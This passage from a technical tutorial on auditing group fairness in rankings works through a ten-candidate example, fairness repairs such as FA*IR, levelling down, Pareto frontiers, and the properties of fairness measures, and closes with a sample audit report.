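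For example, suppose true quality follows the same bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. The judges know the quality of each B exactly, but their estimates for the As have random errors, also with a standard deviation of 1. They select 10% of the candidates.

| How the judges select | As selected | Bs selected | Average quality of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimates | 13.8% | 6.2% | 1.39 |
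| Equal rates | 10% | 10% | 1.50 |
| Estimates corrected for noise | 6.2% | 13.8% | 1.53 |

The result does not extend to the last row, where judges know how noisy their estimates are and can shrink the unreliable ones towards the average. These judges do better than the equal-rates rule, so imposing it on them would lower quality. Emelianov and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may not help when judges already take group into account. It can also do some harm when the shortlist is of intermediate length and a second stage reveals everyone's true quality.

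Representation and accuracy can also conflict when estimates of relevance are less certain for one group than for another. In the experiments in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023), the two groups had the same expected number of relevant candidates, but FA\*IR selected far fewer relevant candidates from group B. A list can therefore meet its representation targets for a group and still miss many of that group's relevant candidates.

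Candidates also react to the rules. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) models candidates who choose how hard to work. In this model, equal selection rates can sometimes raise quality even when the judges correct perfectly for noise. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) finds that strategic behaviour widens the gap between groups in highly selective contests, such as those that accept one candidate in ten. A calculation that treats candidates' quality as fixed would miss both effects.

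### Levelling down

The error difference shrinks if the ranking becomes more accurate for the worse-served group or less accurate for the better-served one. Philosophers call the second case levelling down, and have long used it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

Suppose the equal-merit assumption holds and someone has swapped B4 and B5 in Ranking 3, which is otherwise perfect. An organiser who wants an error difference of zero could swap A4 and A5 as well:

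| Ranking | Group error of A | Group error of B | Error difference | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B4 and B5 swapped | 0.082 | 0.115 | 0.034 | 0.100 |
| A4 and A5 swapped as well | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.141 |
| B4 and B5 put back instead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extra swap makes the ranking equal by this measure, but it increases the error for both groups. The Bs' error rises because A5 now ranks below B4, and mistakes in mixed pairs count against both groups. An auditor who looked only at the error difference would judge the second and third rows equally good. The auditor can detect levelling down by checking whether the error of the worse-served group has fallen.

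When Beutel and colleagues retrained a Google recommender system to narrow the accuracy gap between two groups of items, it ranked the items outside the disadvantaged group less accurately. The original system had probably gained that lost accuracy by using group membership as a shortcut.

If designers limit the gap between the groups, as Narasimhan and colleagues did in their experiments, a model can meet the limit by getting worse for the group that is ahead. The same paper describes an alternative: maximising the lowest value among the overall accuracy and the cross-group accuracies, so that harming the group that is ahead never improves the result. This can leave a larger gap, though, because it doesn't reward closing the gap once the worst-served group can't be helped any further.

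### What repairs have cost

The 2017 experiments with FA\*IR set the pattern for measuring the cost of a repair. Besides the ranking of Black defendants, Zehlike and colleagues tried several other lists and groups:

| List | Protected group | Share before | Share after | Quality kept | Largest fall in rank | Largest score lead over someone ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,500 US students by SAT score | Women | 49% | 57% | 99.96% | 365 | 0.017 |
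| Top 100 German borrowers | Under 35 | 24% | 50% | 99.1% | 30 | 0.114 |
| 1,000 defendants with the lowest predicted risk | Men | 73% | 77% | 100.0% | 161 | 0.119 |

One student fell 365 places, but no student scored more than 0.017 (on a scale from 0 to 1) above anyone ranked ahead of them, because SAT scores near the top are so close together. The harm to an individual therefore looks large when measured by rank and small when measured by score. The quality measure barely changes because FA\*IR rarely alters the first few places, which count most.

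Zehlike and colleagues compared FA\*IR with an older method that gives the protected group's scores the same distribution as everyone else's. For Black defendants, the older method kept 97.8% of the ranking's quality, against 98.6% for FA\*IR. For a list of market analysts on XING, FA\*IR didn't need to change anything and kept 100%, while the older method kept 94.2%. All of these percentages measure the loss of quality if the gap between the groups' scores reflects a real difference.

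More recent studies also find that moderate repairs cause only small losses. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) compares the best hiring policy with the best policy that selects both groups equally on average. The equal policy's expected value was less than 6% lower at a bias factor of 0.7, where 1 means no bias. The rule still had a considerable effect, since without it an employer with 20 places would have selected ten more majority candidates on average.

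*A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) covers rankings that combine several criteria, such as productivity and leadership, when nobody knows how much each should count. The method draws many random sets of weights, ranks everyone under each set, and gives fairer rankings more influence on the final result. This improved the representation of protected groups near the top in both synthetic and real data. But the final ranking can put one person above another who is better on every criterion, which can also happen in the original method when it condenses many rankings into one. Pelegrina and Pelissari think the social benefit justifies such cases. Their argument is much stronger when the criteria themselves are biased against the group.

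### Reading a Pareto frontier

A ranking is Pareto-optimal if no other ranking does better on one measure without doing worse on another. The set of all such rankings is the Pareto frontier, which forms the outer edge of the achievable results on a chart of accuracy against fairness.

People often combine the two measures into one score instead. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, show how this can mislead. In their illustration, three recommendation models have these results:

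| Model | Average of relevance and fairness (higher is better) | Distance from the middle of the frontier (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, the fairest | 0.55 | 0.582 |
| B, the most relevant | 0.425 | 0.578 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.376 |

Model A has the best average because its high fairness score makes up for its low relevance, but it is the furthest from a balanced result. Averaging also makes sense only if a tenth of a point means the same on both scales, which is seldom true.

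Rampisela and colleagues therefore calculate the frontier from the data, choose the point on it that reflects how much weight fairness should have, and measure each model's distance from that point. They tested this on six data sets with four recommendation models and three reordering methods. Existing measures that combine fairness and relevance agreed with this distance inconsistently, and disagreed more on larger data sets. The distance was also more robust than these measures in tests with artificial recommendations and different weights. The study covers fairness to individual items rather than groups, but the method can be used with any pair of measures.

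For our ten people, we can work out the frontier by hand, using the parity difference to measure fairness. We start from Ranking 1 and swap one pair of neighbours at a time, always choosing the swap that reduces accuracy the least if the gap is real.

| Swaps | Parity difference | Overall error if the gap is real | Overall error if the gap is bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Ranking 1) | −0.52 | 0 | 0.141 |
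| 2 | −0.36 | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| 4 (Ranking 3) | −0.20 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.12 | 0.113 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.04 | 0.147 | 0 |

If the gap is real, every row is on the frontier, and choosing between them is a question of values. The slope shows how much error is added for each reduction in parity difference. The first four swaps each reverse two people who are half a point apart, and together they raise the error to 0.0625. The fifth reverses two people who are 1.5 points apart and nearly doubles the error, so Ranking 3 is a natural place to stop. Ranking 2 is far inside the frontier. It has the same parity difference as Ranking 3 but an error of 0.65, so nobody should choose it, whatever their values.

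If the gap is due to bias, the first four swaps improve both measures and the last two only reorder people who are equally good. There is then no trade-off, and the last row is the best ranking on both measures.

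## Choosing measures and reporting the result

We used the parity difference to work out the frontier for the ten people, and another fairness measure would have given a different curve. Researchers have no agreed way to choose a measure. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) notes the lack of a clear criterion and starts with pairwise parity, while Pelegrina and Pelissari use rKL and NDKL alongside a parity measure. Mathematical comparisons of the measures are a better basis for an auditor's choice than habit.

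### Thirteen properties

Schumacher and colleagues listed thirteen properties that a group fairness measure might need, then used proofs and simulations to check eleven measures against them. The eleven are rND, rRD and rKL, attention-weighted rank fairness, pairwise parity, the exposure difference and ratio, and the disparate treatment and disparate impact measures, each as a difference and as a ratio. Six of the properties apply to any ranking, four apply when the ranking covers the whole population, and three apply when it covers a small subset. Most of the tests assume that everyone is equally good, so that differences in merit cannot justify a gap between groups.

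The table gives the properties that matter most in an audit.

| Property | rND, rRD, rKL | Attention-weighted | Exposure difference | Exposure ratio | Pairwise parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows which group is behind | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Has fixed limits | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Improves when a B overtakes an A who is no better | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gives swaps near the top more weight | no | no | yes | yes | no |
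| Averages to the fair value over random orders | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Has the same extremes for any list length | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Has the same extremes for any group sizes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Penalises both groups' exclusion equally | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Suits a ranked subset of a population | no | no | yes | yes | not applicable |

The rows on list length and group sizes matter when comparing rankings. Schumacher and colleagues varied the length from 20 to 500 people and the protected group's share from 10% to 90%, and the range of every measure they tested changed. They left out pairwise parity because they could prove that its range never changes.

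The measure rND can understate unfairness to a small group, even when all its members are ranked last. Suppose 20 of 100 people are Bs and all of them are at the bottom. With cut-offs at every tenth place, rND is 0.50 on its original scale, where 1 is the most unfair. With only ten Bs, all at the bottom, it is 0.36. If the Bs are all at the top instead, rND is 1 in both cases. Small minorities often already face discrimination, so an auditor should not rely on rND to measure unfairness to them.

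The measures in the first two columns have only one of the thirteen properties, fixed limits. Their scores don't show which group is ahead, so moving a B up can make the score worse. Schumacher and colleagues point out that rND and rRD would show the direction without their absolute values, but might then lose their fixed limits. The absolute values are useful for an algorithm that minimises unfairness, because it needs the fair value to be the lowest or highest possible score.

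Exposure measures are the better choice for a ranked subset. Schumacher and colleagues argue that a single B in first place should count for more than a bottom half made up entirely of Bs when both lists are short, and for less when both are equally long. With logarithmic weights, B's exposure is higher with the single B in lists of four, and with the bottom half in lists of six. Pairwise parity does not apply to a subset because it needs the whole population to be in the ranking.

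A measure that satisfies more properties is not necessarily better. Pairwise parity gives every swap equal weight, which is a serious fault if only the first few positions matter. Of the eleven measures, only the two disparate impact measures respond to the order within a group, but adding a constant to every score changes these two and the disparate treatment measures. The disparate treatment difference also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score halves it.

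*hyperFA*IR* adds a fourth family to the top-k, exposure and pairwise measures. Measures in this family compare a ranking with a random process. An auditor needs one of them as well, because none of the eleven measures accounts for chance. The thirteen properties were not written for p-values, which should change with the length of a list because a longer list contains more evidence.

### Why the measures often agree

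Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021) conclude in *Measuring Group Advantage* that improving a ranking by one popular measure improves it by the others too, which seems to contradict all this. They study a process that produces many rankings, rather than just one. The process gives the protected group an advantage α between 0 (always last) and 1 (always first), and each place has some probability of going to a member of that group.

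They make two assumptions about how these probabilities change down the list:

- If α is above the group's share of the candidates, the probability never rises from one place to the next.
- If α is below the group's share, the probability never falls.

When α equals the share, every place therefore has the same probability. Kuhlman and her co-authors prove that rND, rRD, rKL, the size of the exposure difference and the size of the parity difference are then all zero, their minimum value. They also prove that these measures rise and fall together as α changes, except for the parity difference, which the proof leaves out because it counts whole pairs. In their simulations, the parity difference followed the same trend. Skew does not follow this pattern because it goes below zero when a group is under-represented.

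The proof about trends needs more than the two assumptions. It works if we also assume that a higher α gives the group a larger share of the first *k* places for every *k*. This seems reasonable but does not follow from the other two assumptions.

The two studies are compatible, because the measures agree on which rankings are fair and which changes make a ranking fairer, but not on how unfair a ranking is. In the simulations, a group that made up 20% of the candidates and was always ranked last scored about 0.5 out of 1 on rND, rKL and exposure, in line with the 0.50 we calculated. Only the pairwise measure reached its maximum whenever either group was ranked entirely above the other.

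Kuhlman and colleagues recommend choosing a measure according to whether the aim is to minimise bias or only to measure it. They suggest rND, rKL, exposure or pairwise parity for minimising bias. rKL is easier to optimise because it is smooth, and exposure makes sense if the attention curve is known. They recommend pairwise parity for only measuring bias, especially for a minority. They advise against skew and rRD because both can grow without limit. Schumacher and colleagues classify rRD as bounded, but only because their version divides it by its largest possible value.

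Recovered rankings can break the assumptions. In simulations by Ahnert and colleagues, oversampling did this by pushing a group to both ends of the list. The exposure and parity differences can then disagree about which group is favoured. Single rankings can also depart from the average. With cut-offs at 5 and 10, Rankings 1 and 3 are equally unfair by rND but not by the parity difference.

An auditor with many rankings from the same process can test the assumptions by counting how often each place goes to the protected group and fitting the best steadily rising or falling curve to these frequencies. A chi-square test then checks whether the frequencies depart from the curve by more than chance would produce.

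Kuhlman and colleagues tried the test on the top ten quarterbacks in the National Football League as ranked by about 90 experts in each of 15 weeks, with one of the league's two conferences as the protected group. The rankings passed in ten of the 15 weeks. Passing is weak evidence when there are few rankings, because the test then rarely rejects anything. When rankings fail the test, Kuhlman and colleagues suggest computing all the measures and looking closely at unusual cases.

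### Measures that fail or hardly vary

Some measures have defects that matter even before anyone compares their scores. Rampisela examined eight families of measures that score how fairly recommender systems expose individual items. Some could not be computed for certain inputs because they divided by zero. One family did not account for how often a system recommended an item, and another could give the fairest score whatever the system recommended. Most commonly, a measure could not reach the ends of its scale. If a measure with a scale from 0 (fair) to 1 (unfair) can only produce scores between 0.3 and 0.6, a score of 0.5 is close to the worst possible, even though it looks moderate.

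Even a measure that can reach both ends of its scale may hardly vary in practice. Rampisela describes two measures, both on a scale from 0 to 1, that were applied to the same set of systems. The systems scored between 0 and 0.04 on the first, which makes them all look almost perfectly fair, and between 0.6 and 1 on the second.

The thesis does not cover fairness to groups of items, the closest equivalent to groups of candidates. But group measures have similar defects, as our example of ten people showed for skew and the attention-weighted score. Rampisela's remedy for several measures is to rescale the scores so that 0 is the fairest attainable result and 1 is the least fair.

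In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) turned these findings into five questions for people who design measures. The questions are just as useful to auditors, and we can try them on the error difference.

| Question | Answer for the error difference |
|---|---|
| Which inputs make the calculation invalid? | Lists in which everyone has the same true score, because the denominator is zero |
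| What is the range? | For our ten people, −0.40 to +0.40, although each group error can run from 0 to 1 |
| Which rankings give the extremes? | For +0.40: A5, A4, B1, B2, B3, B4, B5, A3, A2, A1 |
| How sensitive is it? | It doesn't respond at all to a uniform bias between groups of equal size |
| Does an existing measure give similar results? | The gap in rank calibration error covers the same pairs without weights |

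Ranking 2's error difference of 0.239 is 60% of the largest possible value, because the measure has a narrow range. Readers who assume the scale ends at 1 may think the difference is modest.

A good group result also doesn't show that individuals fare well. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025), which tested recommendations made by language models, found no measure of individual fairness that could reliably replace group measures. The coefficient of variation was the only group measure that consistently agreed with an individual one, probably because their formulas are similar.

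### Reading the measures together

No single measure can distinguish bias, noise and real differences, but a combination often can. The table applies when the groups are of similar size and the true scores come from an independent source. We count an exposure difference as near zero if it is no larger than ties alone could produce. For our ten people, ties alone produce a difference of −0.100 when the As win every tie.

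| Exposure difference | Cross-group accuracy | Error difference | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Lower when a B is better | Near zero | A uniform bias against the Bs | The gap between the groups' average recovered scores |
| Near zero | Similar for both groups | Positive | A noisy ranking of the Bs | How many comparisons each B had |
| Negative | Equal | Near zero | The Bs have lower reference scores | Where those scores come from |
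| Negative | Lower when a B is better | Positive | A bias that varies among the Bs, or a uniform bias and too few comparisons | The error within each group and in the mixed pairs, separately |
| Near zero | Lower when an A is better | Near zero | A repair that went too far | The ranking before the repair |
| Near zero | Lower when a B is better | Near zero | Bias that hides the Bs' higher merit | The true scores of the top candidates in each group |

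Ranking 1 fits the first row. If the Bs really were 1.5 points weaker, Ranking 1 would fit the third row and Ranking 3 would fit the fifth. Ranking 3 would fit the fifth because it would put the better person first in all six pairs where a B is better, but in only 15 of the 19 pairs where an A is better.

The third row is useless if the reference scores are the recovered scores themselves, because every bias then looks like a real difference.

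Noise can also produce the pattern in the first row when the groups really differ. Suppose the Bs are 1.5 points weaker on average and the judges are unbiased. In mixed pairs, the B leads by an average of 1.2 points when the B is better, and the A leads by an average of 2.3 points when the A is better. Luck overturns smaller leads more often, so in single comparisons the better B would win 74% of the time and the better A 85%. The auditor can avoid mistaking this difference for bias by comparing pairs with the same true gap. At a gap of half a point, the better person wins 62% of the time in either group.

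If the groups differ in size, the auditor should replace the error difference with the separate errors for each type of pair.

### A report on Ranking 1

Suppose the ranking decides which four of the ten candidates get an interview. The report should begin with the choices the auditor made before calculating anything.

| Item | Ranking 1 |
|---|---|
| People ranked | Ten candidates, five As and five Bs |
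| Group labels | Known, not inferred |
| Target share | 50%, the Bs' share of the ten candidates |
| Assumption about merit | Equal merit, confirmed here by the true scores |
| True scores | Given: 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in each group |
| Recovery | Bradley–Terry–Luce scores from an unlimited number of comparisons |
| Cut-off | Four places, one for each interview |
| Significance level | 10%, with the count in the first four places as the main test |

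The results follow, each with the range of values it could have taken for this list. A column for the ranking that unbiased judges would have produced shows how much of each gap comes from ties.

| Measure | Ranking 1 | Attainable range | Unbiased judges (Ranking 3) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs' share of the first four places | 0.25 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | p = 0.26 |
| Selection rate, B minus A | −0.40 | −0.80 to +0.80 | 0 | 95% interval from about −0.7 to +0.2 |
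| Exposure difference, logarithmic weights | −0.185 | −0.271 to +0.271 | −0.100 | p = 0.11 |
| Parity difference | −0.52 | −1 to +1 | −0.20 | p = 0.11 |
| Accuracy when a B is better than an A | 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 1.0 | none from the comparisons |
| Accuracy when an A is better than a B | 1.0 | 0 to 1 | 1.0 | none from the comparisons |
| Error difference | 0 | −0.40 to +0.40 | 0 | none from the comparisons |
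| Overall error | 0.141 | 0 to 1 | 0 | none from the comparisons |
| Average recovered score, B minus A | −1.5 | no limit | 0 | none from the comparisons |

The p-values come from counting the possible orders of As and Bs. For exposure, 27 of the 252 orders are at least as unfavourable to the Bs as Ranking 1. The interval for the selection rates is approximate because it uses the Bayesian method for small groups.

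The last five rows have no uncertainty from the comparisons because the example assumes an unlimited number of them. A real audit would resample the comparisons and give an interval for each row. With 100 mixed comparisons, the interval for the 1.5-point gap would run from about −1.9 to −1.1 at best.

The written finding should include results that conflict. No test of representation is significant at the 10% level, so an auditor who reported only those tests would have passed the ranking. But the ranking places a worse A above a better B in four of the ten pairs where that could happen, and never places a worse B above a better A. Together with an error difference of zero and a gap of 1.5 points in the recovered scores, this is the pattern of a uniform bias against the Bs.

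The report should end with what the auditor could not measure:

- **Small shortfalls.** With five Bs, the main test can reject only if none of them is in the first four places.
- **Other groups.** The data do not include gender, age or any other attribute, so they cannot show how, for example, B women fare.
- **Individual judges.** The analysis pooled all the comparisons, so it cannot show whether a few judges or all of them caused the bias.
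- **Earlier stages.** The results do not cover people who never applied or whom a filter removed before the comparisons.

If a tool inferred the group labels, the report should also give the tool's error rates and the assumptions behind any correction for those errors. Without true scores, the auditor would have to leave the four rows on accuracy and error blank, and could call the 1.5-point gap a bias only by assuming that the groups have equal merit.
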